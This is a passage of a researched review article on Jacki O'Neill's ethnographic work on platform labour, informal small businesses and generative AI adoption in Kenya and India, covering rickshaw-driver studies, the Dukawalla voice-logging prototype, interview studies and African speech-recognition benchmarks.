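# Jacki O'Neill's research on digital work, platforms and livelihoods in Kenya and Africa

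## Platform work, the informal economy and O'Neill's early field studies

Jacki O'Neill is a computer scientist and ethnographer who studies how people work with technology, and the founding director of Microsoft's research laboratory in Nairobi. She grew up in Plymouth, England, studied psychology and then took a master's in computer science at Manchester, and came to ethnography during a doctorate in human-computer interaction, as she told ACM ByteCast (2024), a podcast of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Ethnographers study people in their own setting by observing them and talking with them at length. O'Neill argues that people rarely mention their most routine difficulties in an interview, so somebody has to be there to see them. At Xerox she studied call centres and print shops and, from 2011, crowdwork in India. She then joined Microsoft Research India in Bangalore, where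 she spent about five years working with auto-rickshaw drivers, according to a Microsoft Research podcast (2024). She pitched an African lab to the company, won funding in March 2020 and moved to Nairobi that September. In April 2026 SIGCHI, the ACM's special interest group on computer-human interaction, gave her its Societal Impact Award.

### Work outside formal jobs

Most African workers earn their living in the informal economy, in work and trade outside formal registration, contracts and social protection. *AI and the Future of Work in Africa* (2024), a white paper from a Nairobi workshop that O'Neill helped to organise, gives figures that suggest why. Some 10 to 12 million young Africans enter the labour market each year, but only about 3 million formal jobs are available to them. The other 7 to 9 million must find informal work, create their own jobs or go without.

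The white paper contains four different figures for the size of the informal economy:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 75% | Informal share of total employment, on average over two decades |
| 80% | Informal sector's share of the labour force |
| Up to 85% | African workers in the informal sector, as an upper limit |
| Nine in ten | Rural and urban workers with jobs in the informal sector |

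Different groups of contributors wrote the chapters, which may be why nobody reconciled the numbers. They differ partly because some are shares of the labour force, which includes people looking for work, and others are shares of total employment, which does not. If 80% of the labour force is informal and 7% is unemployed, informal workers make up about 86% of those with a job, close to the third figure. Even the most cautious of the four figures, the 75% based on a 2019 World Bank report, means that formal jobs are the exception.

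O'Neill's work also refers repeatedly to small and medium-sized businesses (SMBs) and platform work. An SMB here is a firm with fewer than 250 employees, though other sources use different limits. Platform work, also called gig work, is paid work that people find or manage through a digital platform, such as ride-hailing, delivery or online tasks. It is hard to classify as formal or informal because the platform records every ride or task, but the worker usually has no employment contract.

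### Crowdworkers and rickshaw drivers

Microsoft Research's *Future workplaces* was an ethnographic project, dating from April 2016, on platforms as a new kind of workplace. The researchers asked who works on platforms, how the work differs from traditional labour, how people experience the complicated relationships between workers, customers, the platform company and algorithms, and what fairer markets for work would look like. O'Neill and several co-authors had already been studying these questions for some years.

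The early field studies began with Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where clients post very small tasks and workers anywhere complete them for small sums. Americans were the largest group of workers on it, followed by Indians. Gupta, Martin and colleagues (2014), in *Turk-Life in India*, described how Indian workers protected their reputations on the site and fitted the tasks around the rest of their lives. Martin, O'Neill and colleagues then used interviews, observations and forum posts to compare Indian and American workers in *Turking In A Global Labour Market*. In a later review of this research, *Between a rock and a hard place*, Muralidhar, Bossen and O'Neill (2022) highlight that people in both countries did the tasks mainly for the money, and that they also put a good deal of unpaid effort into working out what clients wanted and avoiding confrontation with them.

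For *Peer-to-peer in the workplace* (2016), Ahmed, Bidwell and colleagues studied 66 drivers of auto-rickshaws, or three-wheeled taxis, in Bengaluru in 2015. They interviewed 48 drivers and observed 23 at work, with some in both groups. Roughly half of the drivers used Ola, an Indian competitor of Uber. When observing, the researchers followed each driver in a second rickshaw to avoid putting off passengers, and got out at traffic lights and tea breaks to ask questions. Most of the drivers took home 600 to 800 rupees a day (8 to 11 US dollars) after fuel and maintenance, and most were the only earner in the family.

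Ola sent a customer's request to free drivers within a radius that seemed to start at two kilometres. The driver's phone beeped and displayed the names of the pick-up and drop-off areas. He had up to 30 seconds to accept, but in practice only a few, because other drivers were competing for the same ride. An area could be one to five kilometres across, so a driver might learn only after accepting that the pick-up was too far away for the ride to be profitable. It then often took three or four phone calls to find the customer, who might already have taken a passing rickshaw.

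Drivers received the metered fare plus 10 rupees. On days with at least three Ola rides, the company added a bonus, which at peak hours was 40 rupees a ride, or 5 to 7% of a typical day's income. Even so, drivers did not pass up street passengers to wait for Ola customers. Most got two to five Ola rides a day, and most requests came at busy times, when their seats were already full. Ola did little to fill the quiet afternoons, when drivers most needed passengers. A few drivers reported higher earnings or shorter hours, but Ahmed and colleagues found that the basic uncertainty of the day had not changed.

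Customers did better, since they could order a rickshaw to the door and no longer had to haggle. The end of haggling mattered little to the drivers in the study. Nearly all of them used their meters anyway, because the researchers had found them through two organisations that work with drivers, one of which insists on meter use. Other Bengaluru drivers, who charge above the meter when they can, may have had more to lose.

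No one outside the company could see how the algorithm worked. Drivers saw their star ratings go up and down without any link to a particular ride. One noticed that his stars sometimes fell on busy days and rose on days with hardly any passengers. Neither the drivers nor the researchers could establish whether ratings influenced who got the next ride. Drivers also came to need the app to get some of the work, which meant being able to use it. One driver with 35 years' experience, who could not read, believed that newcomers who had phones but didn't know the streets were taking rides that would have been his.

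Ahmed and colleagues thought that drivers had kept their independence because Ola was only one of their ways to find passengers. They warned that this could change if app customers came to dominate the market, but did not expect that to happen soon. But by mid-2018, when Muralidhar interviewed 13 drivers in Bengaluru and the smaller city of Mysuru, Ola and Uber had become a duopoly in urban taxis and many customers had stopped hailing rickshaws on the street. Drivers could no longer make a living from street passengers alone. Muralidhar and his co-authors call this a "new dependency", in which drivers stayed with Ola because their customers had moved there, whether or not the terms were good.

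Ola had also shifted costs to drivers. In 2015 it gave them a locked smartphone and paid for the data. By 2018 drivers bought their own phones, some of them from Ola in instalments, and paid for the data themselves. One driver whose rides suddenly dried up spent half a day or more at the company's office, where staff told him to change his SIM card. But there were also gains that drivers valued. Ten of the 13 now used WhatsApp. Members of one union with more than 500 Ola drivers had used their WhatsApp group to agree to run the government-mandated meter during Ola rides, so that customers could see how much the app's fare differed from the metered fare.

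Muralidhar and colleagues make a good case for dependency, but they interviewed only drivers who were still using Ola, so their study of why drivers stay includes nobody who had left. Only three of the 13 had taken part in the 2015 interviews, and seven could not give a figure for their average earnings. The finding that making a living had become, if anything, more uncertain therefore rests on drivers' accounts of their own lives rather than a comparison of incomes, which a sample this small could not have supported.

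None of these platform studies took place in Kenya. The nearest, *Sociality, Tempo & Flow* by Kasera, O'Neill and Bidwell, is an ethnography of shared taxis in Windhoek, Namibia. African cities had shared rides long before Uber, and the Windhoek drivers had their own rhythms for filling a car. Uber's design did not fit those rhythms, and Kasera and colleagues argued for a different ride-sharing system. The study is a reason not to assume that an app built around one passenger and one destination suits every city, but it concerns a system that drivers had not adopted. O'Neill's findings about working on platforms come from India and, for crowdwork, the United States.

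### Chat in six organisations

*Talking about Chat at Work in the Global South* (McGregor, Bidwell and colleagues, 2019) covers six large organisations, three Indian and three Kenyan, that had adopted Kaizala, Microsoft's chat app for work. Many of their workers already used WhatsApp. The team spent 24 days in the field and held 20 interviews at a government-linked anti-poverty organisation in Andhra Pradesh, and spent seven person-days and held 19 interviews at a private Indian bank. Three managers took part from an Indian state bank. For each Kenyan organisation, the team held a single Skype interview with one member of the head-office staff, so the study's account of Kenya rests on three head-office interviews and none with fieldworkers.

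Chat mostly did not let managers bypass the hierarchy and talk directly to field staff, as they had hoped. Most groups carried announcements, photos and reports with little conversation. When the Andhra Pradesh organisation sent a notice about renewing staff contracts, one fieldworker scrolled past it, thinking it was for somebody else. The next day his manager was urging staff to fill in the form and helping them do so. McGregor and colleagues explain that passing on a message takes work, because middle managers select what matters to their own staff and put it in local terms. A broadcast to some 4,500 phones skips this step. Broadcasts also fill the storage on cheap handsets, and one fieldworker deleted and reinstalled the app every ten days to clear the photos.

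Chat worked well when people in different places needed each other to finish a job. The Andhra Pradesh organisation pays out about 4.5 million cash pensions a month. Its small head-office team could see the totals on a screen but not why a payment was delayed. People in the field explained the delays by message, for example that the cash was late at the bank or the fingerprint scanners had failed.

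The Kenyan cases show what managers wanted from the app. M-Kopa, which sells solar power systems to off-grid households, had about 900 people on Kaizala across its East African operation. Its sales director described posting a poll at the start of a two-hour meeting and getting the answer from the field halfway through. Sales staff sent in photos of receipts and guest lists to claim back the cost of demonstration parties. Mawingu Networks, a rural internet provider, had run a WhatsApp group for the merchants who sell its service, but complaints grew as other merchants joined in. It replaced the group with a Kaizala channel where merchants could write to the company but not see one another's messages. The third organisation, the youth comic publisher Well Told Story, had only just adopted the app and could describe only its plans.

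These companies were young and had less traditional structures than the Indian ones, but McGregor and colleagues found that they too used chat from the top down. The Mawingu case resembles Ola in that the merchants were not employees, and the company could see the whole network while each merchant saw only a small part of it. Unlike the merchants, the Bengaluru drivers had built their own WhatsApp group. The cost of mobile data and the lack of smartphones were a greater obstacle in Kenya than in India.

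### Platform work in Kenya

Evidence on Kenyan gig workers has to come from other researchers. IDinsight's *Economic lives of digital platform gig workers* surveys motorcyclists who carry passengers and parcels for one of the country's major ride-hailing platforms. It covers active drivers, who had completed at least one delivery between April and June 2024, and inactive drivers, who had worked in the six months before that but stopped during those months. About 99% of the drivers were men, and the average age was 32. Half had completed high school, compared with 41% of urban Kenyans, but the share with a college degree was about the same in both groups. Only 19% were born in the area where they now lived and worked. Many had moved for work, but only 8% had moved to work for the platform.

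These drivers most resemble the Indian ones in their debt. In the 2018 Ola study, eight of the 13 drivers leased their rickshaw or were still paying off a loan on it. In Kenya, 64% were renting or financing their motorcycle, and 40% of those who owned a smartphone before joining had rented or financed it. Among drivers with such payments, about 32% had missed essential expenses several times and 28% frequently missed payments. A driver in that position cannot easily stop working during a bad week or turn down a poor fare, however the app is designed. IDinsight measured financial strain here, not whether drivers earn more on the platform than they would off it. About a third had joined for better earnings and another third for extra income to support their families.

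Other Indian findings may apply less well to Kenya. For most of the Bengaluru drivers, Ola brought their first smartphone and first use of the internet, and the skills they gained were the clearest benefit in either study. Kenyan drivers have less to learn from joining a platform, since 89% had a smartphone before they joined, compared with 49% of men aged 15 to 49 nationally, and 82% had a bank account. The barriers to joining also differ. About a fifth of the Kenyan drivers had trouble with paperwork such as certificates of good conduct, which can be slow and expensive to obtain, whereas the worry in Bengaluru was about being able to read the screen.

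The dependency argument is the hardest to apply to Kenya, because it rests on how the rest of the market changed. Indian drivers became dependent on the apps when their street customers moved to them. A Kenyan motorcyclist who can still pick up passengers at the roadside is closer to the Bengaluru driver of 2015 than to the one of 2018, but telling which position a driver is in requires counting where his passengers come from. The inactive drivers in IDinsight's survey show that some people leave. Finding out where they went and whether they were better off would test dependency more fairly than interviewing those who stayed.

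Platform workers include many people besides drivers. Caribou's *Platform Livelihoods*, a study with the Kenyan firm Qhala, draws on interviews with 154 young Kenyans in eight sectors, including ride-hailing and delivery workers, farmers who sell through digital platforms, musicians, cleaners, and people who rent out rooms or equipment. Some use formal marketplaces, while others sell through social media. Caribou's *The Platform Livelihoods Project*, which collects eleven studies from six countries including Kenya, concludes that such livelihoods are more social and more often based on trade than the term "gig work" suggests. At the high end, one worker in five in some markets relies on a platform for at least part of their living, but this is not an estimate for Kenya.

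Research on ride-hailing is of little use for understanding traders who find customers through WhatsApp, because no algorithm assigns their work and no company sets their prices. McGregor and colleagues had found such traders in Namibia and Uganda, including dressmakers and electronics repairers who took orders and sent invoices by chat. In those trades, the app had spread from one small business to another without a head office introducing it.

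## Field studies of how Kenyan small businesses work

### Forty businesses during the pandemic

From April to June 2021, about a year into the COVID-19 pandemic, O'Neill and colleagues studied 40 Kenyan SMBs to learn how the pandemic had affected them, how they had used technology in response, and how the people in them had experienced the change. Awori, Allela and colleagues (2022) report the results in *It's only when somebody says a tool worked for them*.

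The study was qualitative. Its sample included very small, small and medium businesses, both Microsoft customers and non-customers, according to Microsoft Research's project page *Digital Transformation of SMBs in Africa* (2020, later updated). In some of the businesses staff do physical work, and in others they work with information. A sample this varied can show different ways of coping, but not how common each was among Kenyan firms.

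Awori and colleagues call the digital change they found "reactive and opportunistic". The pandemic pushed businesses to use digital tools, and they took what was available instead of following a plan. In *Adapting emerging digital communication technologies for resilience*, Nigerian business people describe a similar move to Instagram and other social media during the pandemic, although they knew how much fake news circulated there. One said that the fear of the business failing outweighed any worry about fake news.

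The change in Kenya was also "social and collective". Microsoft Research explains that when a business goes digital, the change involves the wider ecosystem around it. For example, a wholesaler gains little from taking orders by app if the shops it supplies still prefer to phone. A few unusual businesses did get others around them to change. They belonged to larger conglomerates and had their own IT departments, and in this respect they behaved more like big companies.

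Microsoft had a commercial interest in this work. In *Research and Opportunities to support SMBs in Africa (lightning talk)*, Awori used the study of 40 businesses to suggest how Microsoft could make its products more relevant to such firms and more widely used by them. That interest may be why the project page describes the pandemic as the start of a "digital transformation journey", which presupposes that businesses should continue digitising.

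### Socio-tecture

The team calls this reliance on other people "socio-tecture", meaning the social ties through which Kenyan small businesses start, run and adopt tools. Awori and colleagues argue that these ties matter well beyond technology, influencing how a business starts, how it develops and what keeps it going.

*Social capital and small business productivity* (Boudreaux, 2021) uses a World Bank survey of 1,971 entrepreneurs in Zambia. Belonging to a business or social association helped owners of small informal businesses get credit from suppliers, friends and family, give credit to their own customers, and build relationships with those customers. Businesses with these advantages were more productive. In a shock such as the pandemic, the same ties might affect whether a supplier waits for payment or a regular customer comes back, though Boudreaux measured productivity, not survival.

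A London School of Economics blog post points out that personal networks in Kenya make up for weak formal institutions but often bring social obligations. For example, an owner who started out with a cousin's money may find it hard to refuse the cousin a job.

The title of the 2022 paper sums up its argument about choosing tools by quoting someone who believes a tool will work only once somebody else says it worked for them. This is a sensible rule for a busy owner. The company selling an app has a reason to praise it, and even a free trial takes time that staff may not have. Another trader who recommends the app has already tried it with similar customers, phones and data costs.

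The rule cannot explain how a tool gets its first users, who have to try it without a recommendation. The pandemic may explain this, because it left some owners little choice but to try something, and others could then learn from them. If so, the pandemic explains when businesses changed, and their ties help explain which tools they chose.

Ndiege, Mwaura and Foster also collected Kenyan business owners' stories for *Technology for resilience amid COVID-19 pandemic*, but they start from the view that small businesses in developing countries tend to lack social capital as well as money. That could be true even of owners who know plenty of people, if those people are as short of money and expertise as they are. Such contacts can recommend a chat app, but they can't lend much money or set up an accounting system.

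### A produce seller tries a voice app

The team then built Dukawalla, a prototype assistant that lets businesses of this kind keep sales records by voice. The user says what the business has just sold, and speech recognition turns the words into text. A large language model then sorts the text into a table with four required columns: date, item, units sold and unit price. The app also shows small charts of the results. The paper *Dukawalla* (Ankrah, Nyairo and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial with seven Nairobi businesses between August and October 2023.

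The researchers first spent a week in each business to learn about its context, culture and values, and used what they learned to pick one employee as the main user. That employee received an Android phone with the app installed and used it for two weeks, with researchers on hand only in the first. Each business got a voucher for 30,000 Kenyan shillings. All seven met Microsoft's definition of an SMB, which is a business with fewer than 300 employees. Kenya's own framework sets the limit at 50.

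One of the seven sold fresh produce, and its staff had trouble using the app while serving customers. The administrator could not start recording while people were waiting. When staff did dictate a sale, customers wanted to know why they were saying the purchase out loud. The speech model did not always recognise local words such as *dhania*, Swahili for coriander, so researchers and engineers had to update it during the trial. When the administrator reported selling 0.4 kilograms of spinach, the system could not log the sale until staff gave the weight as 400 grams.

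The model also had trouble with prices. Kenyans often say "bob" for shillings, but the model did not recognise it as money, and either returned an error or entered the amount as units sold. If someone sold an item "at one fifty", a Kenyan listener would understand 150 shillings, but the model could also take it as a time of day or as 1.50 dollars. Participants switched between Swahili, English and other local languages as they spoke, while speech recognition still mostly handled one language at a time.

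Ankrah and colleagues link the awkwardness at the counter to socio-tecture, because earlier research had found that these businesses put relationships before transactions. Most of the other problems were in recognising speech and turning unstructured talk into a table. Better models could fix much of that, but they would not make it less strange to talk to a phone in front of a customer. An accountant at another business called the voice feature "weird" and never tried it. Although the paper is a company's report on its own prototype, it frankly describes how badly parts of the prototype worked.

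### AI for more than one user

*Social by Nature* (Ankrah, Awori and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to generative AI. The paper appeared at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, and its eight authors include all seven from the Dukawalla trial. They argue that many Kenyan businesses had already been digitalising for decades, but in different ways from businesses in Europe and North America. With that history in mind, they consider what generative AI could offer Kenyan firms and how to rethink systems in which people and AI collaborate.

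Socio-tecture is a reason to design AI around groups, because an assistant built for one person with one account fits badly in a business where one employee knows the customer, another keeps the books and a friend outside the firm recommended the tool. The 2024 white paper also called for AI with a more communal focus.

Small business owners in Pittsburgh already share AI tools, even though the tools' design doesn't help them do so. For *Exploring the Role of Social Support when Integrating Generative AI*, Romero Lauro, Bigham and Kotturi (2024) interviewed seven entrepreneurs there and four people who support them. Some entrepreneurs shared the password to a single account. Others worked out prompts together or relied on a trusted person to use the tool for them. One entrepreneur, who owned a dance business and was also a full-time writer, worried about what AI would do to her writing. Her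 spouse told her to learn about it and be less afraid, so she took an online course on prompting. One partner in a two-person letterpress business learned to use ChatGPT from another entrepreneur at an incubator.

The entrepreneurs were unsure of the etiquette of sharing, and working with others could embarrass them or lower their confidence in their abilities. People in the same network may also compete for customers, and a shared assistant that remembers one owner's prices could reveal them to a rival. Romero Lauro and colleagues suggest that designers account for this mix of cooperation and competition.

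The Dukawalla study did not test shared use, since the researchers gave the phone to one employee in each business. A version for groups would need rules for who may record a sale, who may correct it and who sees the totals. It would also have to work for customers at the counter, who hear the recording but have not agreed to use the tool.

Another option is to introduce the software through a group, without changing it. *Towards Designing for Resilience* describes BizChat, an AI tool for writing business plans, which its developers introduced in four workshops at a feminist business incubator and makerspace. They drew on 30 sets of usage logs and interviews with ten entrepreneurs. They report that the project made it easier for participants to seek capital, and that some later helped others in their communities understand AI. Because the tool and the workshops were introduced together, it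 is hard to know how much each contributed.

### Kenya or small firms everywhere?

*Beyond Virtual Bazaar* (2022), a study of social commerce (shopping through social networks) in developing regions of China, found that people there, as in Kenya, waited for somebody to vouch for a tool. They had paid little attention to heavily advertised e-commerce when nobody they knew used it, but took up social commerce because people close to them recommended it. The study links this to a collectivist culture in which family and other close ties shape behaviour.

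If entrepreneurs in Pittsburgh behave similarly, culture cannot be the whole explanation. A more general explanation is that owners lack time, money and technical help, and Romero Lauro and colleagues stress how much networks matter to owners who have little other support. Expertise may matter as well. *Making Sense of AI Limitations* (2025), an interview study of how organisations take up AI, found that people with technical backgrounds wanted numbers on what a tool could do. Among non-technical staff, knowledge spread through informal channels, and trust grew as colleagues shared their experience.

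The Kenyan study also has evidence for the same explanation. The businesses that led change among their partners were Kenyan too, but they had the support of a conglomerate and an IT department. Firms anywhere may therefore typically rely on word of mouth when they have nobody on staff to evaluate a tool. The extent to which social ties affect other parts of the business, such as who lends the money and who gets hired, could be more specific to Kenya. To find out, researchers would need to use the same methods to study similar firms in Nairobi and in a European or American city.

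Awori and colleagues offer socio-tecture as a way to understand SMBs in Kenya and in "similar contexts across the globe". How widely it applies depends on what makes a context similar. Pittsburgh qualifies if the criterion is the lack of an IT department, but probably not if it is weak formal institutions. The contrast with Europe and North America in *Social by Nature* fits the institutional criterion better. O'Neill's later work is more cautious about generalising. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues, 2026) treats Kenya and Nigeria as two particular cases, not as representative of SMBs or the Global South.

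### Do ties cause adoption and survival?

Owners' accounts are good evidence that they consider recommendations when deciding whether to adopt a tool, but weaker evidence that they would not have adopted it without one. Someone who began taking orders by chat in 2020 after a friend praised it might have done so anyway, because customers were staying at home.

The way researchers recruit participants can also make ties look more important than they are. The Dukawalla team relied partly on snowball sampling, in which participants suggest other participants, and the Pittsburgh team recruited through two entrepreneurial hubs. Both methods tend to miss owners with few contacts, who could show how a business manages without them.

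Social ties can also discourage people from adopting a tool. *Making Sense of AI Limitations* records peer pressure against automation, and some of the Pittsburgh entrepreneurs refused to use generative AI where it might damage their reputation, which sometimes reflected attitudes in their networks. Close ties could speed up adoption in one circle of traders and block it in another, so the number of people an owner knows may predict very little about whether they adopt a tool.

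Survival is harder to explain than adoption because a business that had closed for good before April 2021 was unlikely to be among the 40 studied. The study therefore could not compare well-connected firms that survived with well-connected firms that failed. Boudreaux's much larger survey does not resolve this either, because being productive may itself make it easier for a business to get credit and attract customers.

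To better test whether tools spread between contacts, researchers could give a tool to randomly chosen members of traders' associations and see whether their contacts took it up more often than the contacts of members who had not received it. To test whether ties affect survival, they would have to record each firm's ties before a shock and count the closures afterwards.

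## Interviews and a trial on generative AI in small businesses

Staff at small businesses that use generative AI (AI systems that produce text, images, speech or other content on request) still have to turn the output into work that a client will accept. Abdulhamid and colleagues asked workers in Kenya and Nigeria how they do this. Between July and October 2023, the team held 21 interviews with 27 workers, 18 in Kenya and nine in Nigeria, from 21 small and medium-sized businesses. Twelve of the workers owned or had founded their business, and 21 had roles that involved clients. O'Neill, the fourth author, joined a few of the interviews but did not help code the transcripts.

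To qualify, participants had to have used generative AI for work at least three times a week over the previous six months, so the sample leaves out people who had tried the tools and dropped them. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so anyone interviewed in July 2023 must have started within about two months of its launch. Seven of the 18 Kenyan workers came from one law firm and were interviewed together, so most of the study's material on legal work comes from that firm.

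### From draft to client

Abdulhamid and colleagues describe five overlapping practices, the first of which is drafting. One advocate used AI to find a polite way to tell a client that the fees were four months late. The tool suggested wordings that the advocate could then adjust.

Participants had to give the tools some guidance to get a usable draft. A trainer in the power sector began by asking ChatGPT how best to ask it a question. The trainer also heavily rewrote AI-generated training manuals so they could be claimed as original work, partly because of worries about plagiarism. Other participants rewrote drafts until the text sounded like their own writing.

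Many participants also switched between tools. A financial services consultant gave the same prompt to three tools and compared the answers. The user still has to choose an answer, and agreement between the tools is weak evidence that they are right, because similar models can make the same mistakes. Others switched because each tool had known gaps. One used Bing Chat or Google for anything current, since their version of ChatGPT had little information from after September 2021.

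The team calls the fourth practice release work, meaning the checking and sourcing that make an AI-assisted draft defensible enough to send to a client. At the law firm, a librarian checks statutes against the Gazette, the government's official journal, and with the government printers, in case Parliament has changed them. A partner told staff to treat AI output as a starting point and go back to the legislation. A sales and marketing lead at an importer had to do similar work alone. ChatGPT's answers seemed right, but the links it cited led to error pages, so the sales lead had to search for real sources to support its claims.

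Researchers already used the term "articulation work" for coordinating people and tasks. Abdulhamid and colleagues argue that release work is different because one person can do it alone and because the need for it comes from an outside audience. The distinction is useful for small firms because the law firm can share the checking among several people, while a sole owner has to do all of it or send the draft unchecked.

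Sometimes the AI output didn't match local institutions, languages, or how people and places look and sound, a problem the team calls context misfit. The chief executive of an outdoor recreation company asked for a picture of a Black man on a hike and got "a black face and white man's hair". A picture of a Kenyan landscape had snow in it. The voice tool could pronounce Nairobi, London and Everest but not smaller local places, and the company's work increasingly involved local languages. Itineraries improved when the prompt named the exact destination. Training the system to fix the other problems looked like a long process, and the company gave up after paying for one month.

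The lawyers got "Americanised" answers even from tools connected to the internet, a version of the problem that better pronunciation would not fix. One tool missed a scanned Kenyan court case that changes how lawyers read a statute. A lawyer who relied on such an answer could lose a case, even if the answer was fluent and mostly accurate.

### When checking cancels the saving

The financial services consultant said that tasks which used to take two hours now took 30 minutes, or 40 at most, a saving of 80 to 90 minutes. Extra checking could cancel that saving. Suppose a 40-minute draft contains 16 facts that need a source, and finding each source takes five minutes. The sourcing adds 80 minutes, so the job takes two hours again. If only one draft in four needs that much checking and the rest need none, the average saving is still an hour a task.

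Only the consultant's times in this sum come from the study, and nobody timed the tasks. The consultant also reported checking every response before using it, so the 30 to 40 minutes may already include some of the release work. Still, the sum suggests why the same tool could be well worth using for payment reminders, which contain few facts, but not for market research. Several participants made roughly this distinction and used Google for statistics.

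### Workable participation

Abdulhamid and colleagues propose "workable participation" as a test of whether generative AI democratises skilled work, which is stricter than the common test of whether anyone with a phone can try it. Workable participation means being able to produce locally credible, accountable work with AI, with an acceptable amount of time, checking and risk. The outdoor company paid for access to the tools but did not have workable participation in pictures or voice.

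A partner in a contracting business used AI to help write a joint proposal in a field the partner barely knew. The partner thought the contribution went far beyond what many people with experience in the area had managed. It may have, but the power-sector trainer warned that people cannot review output outside their expertise. The interviews don't show which of them was right about this proposal. Workable participation is difficult to use as a measure for the same reason, because the worker decides which downsides are acceptable and may not know the risk. The team offers it as a way of looking at these interviews, not as a general metric.

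The paper ends with four design directions, all aimed at the moment when a draft leaves the worker for the client:

- **Show sources before the draft goes out.** The tool would mark each factual claim as either backed by a source the worker can open or unverified. It would also produce a record of sources and retrieval dates to send along with the work. The danger is a citation feature that only looks reassuring, like the dead links.
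- **Let workers keep their own voice.** An editable profile would carry a worker's style from one session to the next, and a guide would help turn a vague aim into a usable prompt. Workers would need to be able to override the profile easily, or everything they write might start to sound the same.
- **Help people choose between tools.** Software could show where several tools agree or disagree on a particular claim, so that the worker knows what to check first. It should not present agreement as proof.
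- **Use local material, and admit failure early.** Workers could restrict the tool to their own sources, such as the scanned court case. If it cannot produce a convincing local accent, it should tell them before they pay for a month.

The team did not build or test these proposals. *Evaluating Beyond the Screen* (Zhao, Pineda and colleagues, 2026), a US study, comes closest to testing the first. It extended BizChat, the business-planning tool, to link each claim in a plan to what the owner had typed. Fourteen people at workshops in Maryland then checked their plans, partly by discussing them in pairs and groups. These links would expose an invented product or a wrong price, but not an outdated statute, because they point only to the owner's own notes. Checking in a group would suit businesses that rely on socio-tecture, though client confidentiality would limit what a law firm could share.

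### Which failures have eased

The interviews are a snapshot of early use, and Abdulhamid and colleagues warn against reading them as an assessment of current tools. The researchers do not estimate how many firms use AI or compare Kenya with Nigeria. Because they interviewed in English, they may have missed people who mostly write prompts in Swahili, Hausa or a mixture of languages.

The September 2021 cut-off no longer applies, since current chatbots are trained on much newer material and can search the web. The lawyers' complaint about getting American answers is harder to dismiss, because the tools they used already had web access.

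O'Neill's team has tested how well models understand the way young people in Nairobi write. The test messages came from two WhatsApp health groups for young people living with HIV, and mix English, Swahili and Sheng, the city's slang. In *Beyond Metrics*, Ochieng, Gumma and colleagues (2024) asked seven models to label each message positive, negative or neutral and explain why. Mistral-7b, a small open model, scored best overall, but about 94% of the messages were neutral, so a model could do well by rarely choosing another label. GPT-4 was better at identifying the rare negative messages, most of which were in Swahili or mixed language, and at explaining what the words meant, but it still handled cultural nuance inconsistently.

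Ochieng, Thieme and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Beyond Labels*, analysed the same chats again using new labels. On the 6,121 messages where two Kenyan annotators agreed, the best models scored about 0.9 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The other 76 messages were harder, and only four models gave usable explanations for them. "Sawa tu", for instance, literally means "just okay" but can express resignation. When the researchers used GPT-4 to rewrite messages so that they expressed the opposite sentiment, the open model LLaMA-3-8B returned a valid label for as few as 37.6% of examples, while the two GPT-4 models labelled them all.

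The two studies used different labels and samples, so their scores do not measure progress between 2024 and 2025. GPT-4 was already available when the interviews took place. The results suggest that much of the difficulty with everyday Kenyan text depended on which model a worker had, and that a paid subscription could have removed some of it in 2023. Neither study tested whether models could draft messages that a Kenyan client would find natural, which is harder than reading a message correctly.

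Speech recognition offers a clearer comparison, because O'Neill's laboratory has run older and newer models on the same recordings. In *PazaBench*, Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues (2026) tested 52 openly available models on 39 African languages. The word error rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken, so it can exceed 100%. The researchers rank the models by the character error rate, which does the same for characters and which they consider more informative for languages with complex word forms or non-Latin scripts. The table gives the median across languages for five of the models.

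| Model | Word error rate | Character error rate | Seconds of speech transcribed per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnilingual ASR, largest version | 34% | 9% | 7.5 |
| Omnilingual ASR, small fast version | 54% | 16% | 639 |
| Meta's MMS | 52% | 16% | 304 |
| Microsoft's Paza version of Phi-4 | 96% | 46% | 40 |
| OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 | 98% | 81% | 54 |

Whisper, a standard choice for speech recognition in 2023, gets almost every word wrong in the median language. The best Omnilingual models, released in 2025, get about a third wrong, so a trader dictating sales would still have to correct most entries. Error rates are lower for Swahili than for most of the other languages because more training data exists for it. The best model is also slow, even on the expensive data-centre chip the researchers used.

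Microsoft's own model has a high error rate partly because the table covers 39 languages and its developers adapted it for only six, all Kenyan. Microsoft Research's *Paza*, which announced these models, reports lower error rates than the original Phi-4 in all six languages. Farmers tried early Swahili and Kikuyu versions of the Paza models on ordinary phones, and the team used the farmers' feedback in later training. The live *PazaBench Leaderboard* has since grown to 61 languages and 53 models.

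Muchai and colleagues did not test noisy recordings or speech that switches between languages, both of which occurred at the produce seller's counter in the Dukawalla trial. Some of the test recordings may also have been in the models' training data, which would inflate the scores. Nahabwe, Kagumire and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages*, still name the shortage of labelled recordings as a main constraint.

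Recognising an African accent is also a different task from producing one. An IT company founder in the interviews had his voice cloned, and the clone had a British or American accent. Slator's *Academia and Big Tech Building the Core Infrastructure for African Language AI* reports that Google has released WAXAL, a collection of African speech that developers can use to build both speech recognition and synthetic voices. The release is not evidence that synthetic voices have improved. None of these benchmarks cover Kenyan case law or pictures of Kenyan hikers.

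### A randomised trial with 640 entrepreneurs

While O'Neill's team was interviewing, Otis, Clarke and colleagues were running a randomised trial in Kenya that gave some business owners an AI adviser and tracked their revenue and profit. They reported it in a 2024 working paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, which Microsoft helped fund. The latest version appeared in the journal *Management Science* in 2026, with "AI" spelled out in the title.

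The researchers recruited 640 entrepreneurs through Facebook advertisements. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had run the business for a year. After three rounds of surveys, they randomly gave 322 owners a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp and 318 a set of business training guides. The assistant answered each question with three to five suggestions suited to small Kenyan firms. For example, it would suggest raising money through a *chama*, an informal savings group, where an ordinary chatbot might suggest venture capital. Four more surveys followed over about two months, and 97% of the owners completed every one.

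On average, the assistant made no detectable difference to revenue and profit. In the working paper, the estimated effect was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.06 to 0.16. That interval includes a modest average gain but excludes one of about 0.4, the largest found in earlier experiments with narrower tasks.

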